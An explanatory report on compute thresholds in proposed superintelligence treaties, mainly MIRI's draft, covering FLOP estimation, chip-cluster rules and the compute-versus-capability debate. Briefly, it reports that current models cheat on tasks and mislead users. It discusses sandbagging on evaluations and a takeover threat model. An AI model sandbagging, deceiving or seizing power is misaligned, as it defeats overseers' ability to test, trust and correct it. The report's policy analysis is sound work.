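# Training-Compute Thresholds in Proposed Superintelligence Treaties

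## What is training compute, and why would a treaty limit it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to make an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs of 2025 took several times 10^26 FLOP, a number with 27 digits.

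Several draft international agreements would prohibit any training run above a fixed number of operations, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

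### How a model comes to exist

A language model is a neural network, which in practice is a long list of numbers called parameters. Together, the parameters determine the model's output for any input. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 and used as the worked example below, has 671 billion parameters.

The network's parameters start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

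This first, large-scale stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is any later training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, or training on examples of good answers. Both stages count towards training compute because both change the model's parameters. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, without changing its parameters.

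FLOP, a total count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a speed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in half precision, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. The number of FLOP it contributes to a training run depends on how long it runs and how close it gets to that peak speed.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Few developers publish how much compute they used to train their models, so outsiders estimate it. The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that database, describes two main methods and recommends the one that calculates the number of operations from the model's size and training data.

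That count rests on a short piece of reasoning. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, in which the program works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence the rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models need a correction. DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network is divided into many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek (2024), the company that built it, reports that each token activates about 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, and that pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so the sum is:

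6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high. The calculation covers only pre-training, but the later stages added little in this case. Of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for all of training, post-training took 5,000, and an intermediate stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000.

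The same reasoning applies to inference, which needs only the forward pass. At 2 × 37 billion FLOP per token, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a thousand-token answer. It could generate more than 40 billion such answers before using as much compute as its pre-training did.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

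Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance that they achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For large runs, it is typically 30 to 50%. For example, OpenAI trained ImageGPT, an image model released in 2020, using 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

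DeepSeek published enough to try both methods on one model. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China with the same peak speed, so they ran at roughly 35% of their half-precision peak, as expected. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a coarser 8-bit format, which has about twice the peak speed, and utilisation was closer to 17% of that peak. An outsider who knew about the 8-bit format and assumed a normal 40% utilisation would have estimated more than twice the true total.

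When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI falls back on a third approach and estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute. When Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model that took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the curve gave 4.6 × 10^24. Because the method assumes that compute produces capability, its estimates cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

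### Known models on the scale

The table runs from just below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft, to the largest published estimate. Most figures are from Epoch AI's list as of mid-2025. The Grok 4 figure is from a later summary in which Epoch AI calls that model's training run the largest known, and the gpt-oss-120B figure is from Scher and colleagues.

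| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGPT (OpenAI) | 2020 | 8.1 × 10^21 | Utilisation and number format assumed |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | 2017 | above 10^23 | Among the first two models past this mark |
| Llama 3, smallest version (Meta) | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Treated as known |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Treated as known |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Counted from published figures |
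| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | Approximate |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
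| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | No grade given |

The grades allow more error than their names suggest. Epoch AI defines three bands, within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, and each is meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The labels in the table appear to match these bands. The list labels GPT-4 "low precision", but the guide cites it as an example of the loosest band because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either way means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from below the MIRI ceiling to above the figure for Grok 4.

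The highest figure in the table is not a reliable maximum, because Epoch AI gave no estimates for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judged only that each probably took more than 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Much of this uncertainty comes from secrecy that a treaty body would not face. An inspector with access to the training code and data can count parameters and tokens, as anyone can for DeepSeek-V3, and estimate the training compute to well within a factor of two.

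### Why more compute has meant more capable models

According to the counting formula, more compute allows a larger network, more training text, or both. A larger network can store more patterns, and more text gives it more to learn from. As the two grow, errors in predicting the next token fall in a smooth, fairly regular way. Better prediction seems to require more than grammar. A network that has learned some mathematics or programming is better able to predict the last line of a proof or the next line of a program.

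Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and for about five years each generation of models was consistent with them. Confidence then dipped. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, recalls reports in late 2024 that larger pre-training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains, and the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5 a few months later, but argues that the race to scale up pre-training is not over. Scaling laws describe average prediction error and do not predict which new abilities will appear at which size.

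Compute is also only one of the inputs to a model's capability. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, took less than a tenth of that, and DeepSeek reported that it outperformed every other openly released model, including Llama. The performance comparison relies on the company's own tests, but the compute figures are reliable because they come from straightforward counting. This trend is called algorithmic progress: better methods and better data lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. It is the main reason a fixed number of FLOP does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. This report later discusses how quickly it weakens a compute limit.

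### What the drafters fear

Scher and colleagues list several dangers from advanced AI, including mass unemployment, new biological weapons, wars that start because one side fears losing its nuclear deterrent, and police states with unlimited surveillance. They think humanity could probably survive all of these. Their central fear is an AI system that stops being a tool and can permanently take power from humans. It might then kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

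The argument depends on how models are trained. Developers can reward behaviour but cannot write a goal directly into a model's parameters, and no one can reliably tell from the parameters what the model will do in a new situation. Current models already cheat on tasks and mislead users against their developers' wishes. The drafters take this as a sign that present methods would not produce a trustworthy superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds one with today's techniques.

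Many researchers would not go that far, and the drafters do not try to prove the point in full. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The drafters also concede that a halt would give up beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse.

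A treaty would stop training before a dangerous system exists, without waiting until one looks imminent, partly because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce dangerous abilities. Training is also easier to control than inference. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips working together, which makes it possible to find and inspect. A finished model needs far fewer chips, and anyone with a copy of its parameters can run it. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls would have to cover inference as well, and the drafters expect these to be much more invasive. A model able to do AI research would be a particular problem, because it could find more efficient algorithms that offset the restrictions on hardware.

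### Lines that trigger duties and lines that prohibit

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but for a different purpose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Developers may legally train such a model, but they must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold by mid-2025.

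A prohibiting threshold bans such runs. The ceiling in the MIRI draft is ten times lower and would have prohibited training any of those 33 models.

Setting a threshold at the wrong level has different consequences for a threshold that triggers oversight than for one that prohibits training. A trigger is only a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and later evaluations can show that the model poses little risk. If a prohibition catches a harmless model, the model is never trained, and no one learns that it would have been harmless. If a prohibition is set too high, a dangerous training run can legally go ahead, with no later check unless the treaty provides one.

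Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A developer planning a training run above the lower threshold would have to report it in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Because either side could refuse, this threshold is much closer to a prohibition than the European one.

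## What does the MIRI draft prohibit, and at what numbers?

Four of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles establish the compute limit. Article II defines the terms and sets the numbers, Article III says who may change them, Article IV contains the rules for training, and Article V covers chips. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study and includes them to make the proposal concrete. It says a real treaty might leave such details out of its main text, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

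There are three thresholds.

| Name in the draft | Level (FLOP) | Rule for a run above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Needs a report in advance, approval from inspectors, and approved techniques |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Prohibited if the run is post-training |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Prohibited |

### What counts as a training run

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, and large searches in which a developer trains many trial versions to find the best settings. The definition excludes inference, even when better prompts improve a model's output, so running an existing model doesn't count toward any of the three thresholds, however many people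 use it.

The draft also defines AI broadly, as any system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The drafters adapted this definition from a US Senate bill on AI whistleblowers and concede that it may be too broad, since they don't want to regulate spellcheckers. As written, the limit applies to a model that reads medical scans as well as to a chatbot.

In the draft, "post-training" also covers any training of a model "created before this Agreement entered into force", even if that training is simply more pre-training. This clause limits each such run to 10^23 FLOP. Without it, a company could take a model already far above the ceiling, such as GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and pre-train it for another 9 × 10^23. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, and no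 treaty could recall the copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but prohibits large modifications.

The clause could have odd results. Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model when the treaty takes effect, and needs another 4 × 10^23 to finish. The total would be under the ceiling, but if the partly trained model counts as an existing AI, the remaining work is post-training at four times the permitted level. The developer could, with approval, start again from scratch, even though that would use more compute than finishing the original model.

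The draft's commentary explains the post-training ceiling as a limit on modifying older models, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run. A new model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would break the rule, even though its total training compute is below 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's summary of the draft likewise doesn't limit the ban to older models.

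The thresholds apply to each run separately, and neither Article II nor Article IV requires adding up successive runs on the same model. Someone could fine-tune an old model twelve times at 9 × 10^21 FLOP, staying below the Monitored Threshold each time, and reach 1.08 × 10^23 in total. Inspectors could argue that twelve consecutive runs are one computational process, and they might be right, but the draft does not settle the point.

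### The counting rule

The draft requires two counts of a training run's operations, one raw and one converted to 16-bit half precision, and uses whichever is higher. With only the converted count, a developer could halve the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit numbers. With only the raw count, a developer could do fewer operations in a higher-precision format.

It does not spell out the conversion. Its measure of chip speed, however, multiplies operations by the number of bits, which suggests this formula:

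counted FLOP = the larger of (operations performed) and (operations performed × bits per number ÷ 16)

Article IV prohibits a run of 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit format. Its half-precision equivalent is 0.9 × 10^24, which is under the ceiling, but the raw count is higher, so the raw count applies. Article IV also prohibits a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format. Its raw count is under the ceiling, but its half-precision equivalent is 1.2 × 10^24, which is over.

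The rule does not specify which operations count as part of the run. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts before the program adjusts its parameters, and those attempts are arguably part of optimising it. This is harder to argue for training examples that a separate model writes in advance, because writing them does not optimise any model's parameters, though it can take a great deal of computing.

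### The presumption about aim

The draft's broadest prohibition has no numerical threshold. Article I bars member states from developing superintelligence, seeking to develop it, or permitting activities that materially advance toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector cannot apply that test to a training run that has not started, and waiting to test the finished system would be dangerous.

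Article II(2)(a) avoids the problem with a presumption. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The clause gives the accused no way to rebut this assumption. If a government secretly trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the draft would treat the government as having pursued superintelligence, even if it opened its code and data after the run was discovered and showed that the model only reads X-rays.

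The presumption matters most in Article XII, on enforcement. It permits "Protective Actions" against anyone who, on credible evidence, is pursuing activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Aim would normally be the hardest thing to prove, but here the FLOP count serves as proof. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews it afterwards. A strike on a hospital's X-ray model would presumably be found disproportionate, but the hospital would still have broken the limit, despite its good intentions.

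The MIRI draft notes that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer words. One precedent it cites is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so a 200-kiloton test would have violated the treaty whatever its purpose.

An unauthorised run above the ceiling is a violation regardless of intent or capability, but staying under the ceiling does not guarantee compliance. A group that openly sets out to build superintelligence violates Article I even if its runs are tiny, and the Coalition Technical Body can pause a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if it shows worrying abilities. Article VIII separately restricts research into more efficient training methods.

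It is less clear whether the presumption covers someone who trains at 5 × 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. The run is unauthorised and breaches Article IV, but the presumption refers to "limits", and a duty to report may or may not be one. If it is, a university laboratory that carelessly fails to report a run would be treated as having attempted to build superintelligence, not just as having broken a reporting rule.

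### Three runs under Article IV

A run of 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens, is below the Monitored Threshold, so the developer does not need permission or have to report anything. The developer is also not limited to the list of approved techniques, but the ban on restricted research still applies.

**A run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP** could train a model with five billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens of text. The run would use about one sixty-sixth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The treaty binds states, so the developer's government must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body before it begins. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision, either at the facility or through a secure system, and may refuse the run if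 they do not get enough access.

Inspectors from the United States and China must then be physically present at the training facility and approve the run in writing. Either country can refuse or demand changes. This applies wherever the developer is, so a French company would need approval from both countries. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Coalition Technical Body maintains. They may not take away data or storage devices. Since developers often adjust runs in progress, the agency also approves a set of small changes in advance.

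Once training starts, the agency can monitor it and ask for copies of the model, both during training and after it is finished. If the agency sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order that run, or a class of similar runs, to pause. Under Article XIII it can also require tests of the finished model, and the results help it decide whether to change the thresholds.

If the developer spent the same 5 × 10^22 FLOP on further training of an older model, the procedure would be identical, because post-training below 10^23 FLOP is permitted with approval. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors could approve the pre-training of a new model, but Article IV prohibits further training of an old one.

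Article IV prohibits a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if it is reported in advance. A government that discovers such a run in progress on its territory must halt it and report it.

The only exceptions are carve-outs, which the Coalition Technical Body may authorise for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. A carve-out can allow training above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, and can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A maker of self-driving cars might well obtain one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to persuade the Director-General that its model was safe, and either the United States or China could still veto the carve-out.

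### Sixteen chips

Article IV depends on knowing who has the chips, so Article V requires each government, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, to place every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body and opened to monitoring. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

The draft covers a cluster if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s (15,824 trillion half-precision operations a second) or its combined memory exceeds theirs (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. The draft uses 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Chips that share a job form one cluster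 even if they are far apart and connected by a slower link.

The memory test is meant to hinder training spread across many small sites. Twenty chips, each with a tenth of an H100's speed and the same 80 gigabytes of memory, would together be only as fast as two H100s. They would still be covered, because they have 1,600 gigabytes in total.

Three standard H100 servers in one building, with eight chips each, make a covered cluster, but two do not because their 16 chips only equal the limit. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. It says one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 of them would take roughly 50 to 160 home computers. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

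How much training could such a cluster do without anyone watching? The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 1,978 trillion operations a second, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 chips × 1.978 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed the cluster needs about 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The drafters conclude that reaching the Monitored Threshold on undeclared chips would be feasible, but reaching the Strict Threshold would be somewhat impractical.

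The MIRI draft does not give the time needed to reach the middle threshold, the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare could pass it in about 73 days. Keeping an illegal project going for that long is more plausible than doing so for two years to produce a model that would by then be out of date. The project could start from the older models that the ceiling is meant to protect from large modifications, since anyone can download them.

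On 16 chips, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would occupy 671 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory even at 8 bits each, not counting the working copies that training requires, so a violator would probably choose a smaller model or adjust only some of the parameters. Utilisation might also be lower than 50%. DeepSeek managed about 17% of the 8-bit peak, and at that rate 10^23 FLOP would take seven months. But a 16-chip cluster could well do better, because DeepSeek had to coordinate far more chips, which is harder.

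Useful post-training can take less than 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for V3. If the chips ran at the same speed as in pre-training, post-training used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the Monitored Threshold. Anyone could repeat a stage of that size on an old model without reporting it.

For larger clusters the times shrink in proportion. The table extends the drafters' figures to the post-training ceiling.

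| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

These times are best cases, since utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. Even so, a large data centre could exceed the ceiling in an afternoon, so the draft requires continuous on-site verification of what declared chips are doing. The long times at the top of the table are a safeguard only if the number of chips really is that small.

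Not every covered cluster would be monitored at first. Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but the drafters' timetable is slower. It puts clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and it allows two years for the rest. During those two years, someone who hid a cluster of 90 H100-equivalents could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in about 130 days. The drafters think data centres with 10,000 chips can probably be located, but they are uncertain about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

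### Changing the numbers

The Coalition Technical Body can change the thresholds and the size of a covered cluster, but any member of the Executive Council can veto the change. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can make a change immediately, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

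The MIRI draft mentions one possible revision, lowering the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double the time the largest undeclared cluster needs to reach each limit, to about 15 days for the Monitored Threshold, 146 days for the post-training ceiling and four years for the Strict Threshold. Inspectors would also have many more clusters to find, and clusters of that size are the hardest to detect.

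None of the figures has changed since November 2025. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the three thresholds, the 16-chip line, the double approval and the thirty-day emergency power, but leaves out the memory test for clusters. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, which refers readers to the full paper for the treaty text. Its main body gives the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds but omits the post-training ceiling, as did the Scher team's original announcement. Someone who read only the conference version would conclude that adding 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training to an old model requires approval from inspectors, when the full draft prohibits it.

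## Why count compute instead of measuring capability?

In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer a limit based on the capabilities of the trained system, but that no one can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They call compute "an available proxy", meaning a quantity that inspectors can measure in place of capability.

The argument for counting compute is that a ban has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. The plan for a training run can be used to calculate how much compute the run will use, but not to predict what the model will be able to do. If compute tracks capability closely enough, a ceiling on compute will also limit capability.

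Two works that the drafters cite disagree about compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the best measure regulators have for identifying risky models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds in current policies shortsighted and likely to fail. Both papers cover American and European rules that impose duties on developers, and neither discusses a ban.

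### Why not test the model as it trains?

Training is gradual, so a treaty could in principle allow runs of any size and stop each one when the model began to look dangerous. The MIRI draft lets inspectors ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through) from runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The drafters don't trust this method for larger runs, and would rather set a conservative limit than risk stopping a run too late.

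The available tests are also too weak for such a scheme. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose the tests that suit them or make a model underperform on purpose. A deceptive model can also do this itself. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

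The researcher Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. If so, a treaty could use failed tests to clear models. But if a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, a failed test no longer shows that the ability is missing.

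Checkpoints are also hard to evaluate because a model in the middle of pre-training has had none of the later training that makes it useful. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An inspector would have to fine-tune each checkpoint well to find out what the finished model could do.

Testing may not have become easier since then. In a late-2026 statement on superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It also said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work.

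### Predicting abilities from a plan

According to Heim and Koessler, more compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk.

According to Hooker, researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for the relationship between compute and loss on text held back from pre-training. Attempts to predict performance on actual tasks often give murky results. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically or seemed to appear all at once. Many scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires paying to train a model. Policymakers need predictions far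 beyond the existing data, where scaling laws are least reliable.

Hooker's evidence supports the drafters' claim that no one can predict abilities in advance, but it also undermines their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If no one knows which abilities appear at which scale, no one can show that this limit is in the right place. Hooker also says no government has justified the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in European and American policy. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they set the limit low.

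Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. In an essay that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He describes the serious cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which came to light with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as a "discovery". Anthropic had foreseen the danger in general terms, but a treaty that limits a named ability would have required knowing the specific risks and how to test for them.

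### What an outsider can count

Heim and Koessler note that companies already estimate a training run's compute in advance, because large runs cost millions of dollars and tie up tens of thousands of chips.

Outsiders can check the figure too, or at least cap it. Suppose inspectors find 100 H100s in a building and know that they have been there for 30 days. Even if every chip ran at its 8-bit peak the whole time, the site could have done no more than:

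100 × (1.978 × 10^15) × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about half the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so nobody has completed a prohibited run on those chips alone, and inspectors can tell this without examining any files. No similar calculation puts an upper limit on what a model can do.

Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out chips can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. This advantage matters less under the MIRI draft, because anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must hand over all the code and data. It still matters for undeclared runs, where the only evidence inspectors have may be chips and electricity use.

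Hooker argues that the compute thresholds of 2024 left so much undefined that developers could easily manipulate them. The MIRI draft fixes some of this by specifying how to treat number formats and by counting every kind of training. It does not address her point that real products often combine several models. A company could train ten specialised models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and have them pass work to one another. Each would need approval, but none would exceed the ceiling, because the draft counts each run separately.

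Heim and Koessler would exclude post-training from the count. In 2024 it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, and recounting the compute for each version would be a burden. Post-training has since grown relative to pre-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by giving V3 a long course of reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24, so the later training added roughly a fifth. These rough figures support the MIRI draft's decision to count post-training.

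### How closely compute tracks capability

Hooker's main evidence is a list of large models that do worse than small ones. One is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, which Meta's Llama 3 easily beats with its smallest version of 8 billion. The comparison is more striking in FLOP. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took:

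6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The small Llama took 7.2 × 10^23. A ceiling of 10^24 would have prohibited the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

She also tracked a public leaderboard for open models. Over two years, the average score of the best small models, those with fewer than 13 billion parameters, rose from about 39% to 77%. She credits better data and training methods, including training on text written by larger models.

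Heim and Koessler accept that methods improve, but they don't think this makes compute an easy measure to evade. For a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit gets a less capable model, whereas it might well be able to lower a test score without losing much ability. They call better algorithms natural progress and think any change in the relationship between compute and risk will probably be gradual.

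More training compute reliably means more capability among models built with the same methods, but often not among models from different years or laboratories. A treaty that lasts for decades would apply the same threshold to models built with many different methods, so it would depend on the less reliable comparison. This is why the drafters would also restrict research into better methods.

Compute also doesn't reflect some differences unrelated to capability. Hooker points out that two models may take the same number of FLOP even if only one has had safety training. Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. The 2023 American executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, but Hooker sees no sign that it was decidedly riskier than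 its predecessors. She adds that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping such data to less than half of the training total.

A ban can tolerate blocking many harmless models, but not missing a dangerous one. Blocking another Falcon would deprive the world of a mediocre chatbot, or at worst a useful product, while a dangerous model trained under the ceiling would defeat the treaty's only purpose. The drafters therefore don't need compute to correlate closely with capability, as long as no model below the ceiling is dangerous. This makes Hooker's small models a bigger problem for them than her poor large ones. None of those small models came close to superintelligence, but they show that models under a fixed ceiling are becoming more capable.

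More recent statements from developers suggest that compute still predicts capability. Amodei writes that more than a decade of evidence now supports the scaling laws, by which he means that general cognitive ability rises predictably with compute. Hooker would not accept so strong a claim, and Amodei's company has a large stake in its being true.

### Laws that use compute to assign duties

The American compute thresholds, like the European one, impose duties on developers but don't prohibit anything. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. Amodei, whose company supported both state laws, describes them as transparency measures that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical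 incidents.

| Rule | Line (operations) | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces risks, reports incidents, secures the model |
| US executive order (2023 to 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Developer reports plans, security measures and test results |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer discloses safety procedures and reports incidents |
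| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model without a carve-out |

The European law also provides ways to correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer whose model crosses 10^25 may try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the data. Under the MIRI draft, the technical agency can pause monitored runs and lower the thresholds, which gives some protection against harmful models below the ceiling. But the draft offers no comparable way to rebut its presumption that an unauthorised run above the ceiling was aimed at superintelligence.

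*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that compute can be measured, predicted before development and verified by outsiders. It nonetheless recommends against using compute alone, partly because compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. The report suggests that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first screen for developers who deserve a closer look.

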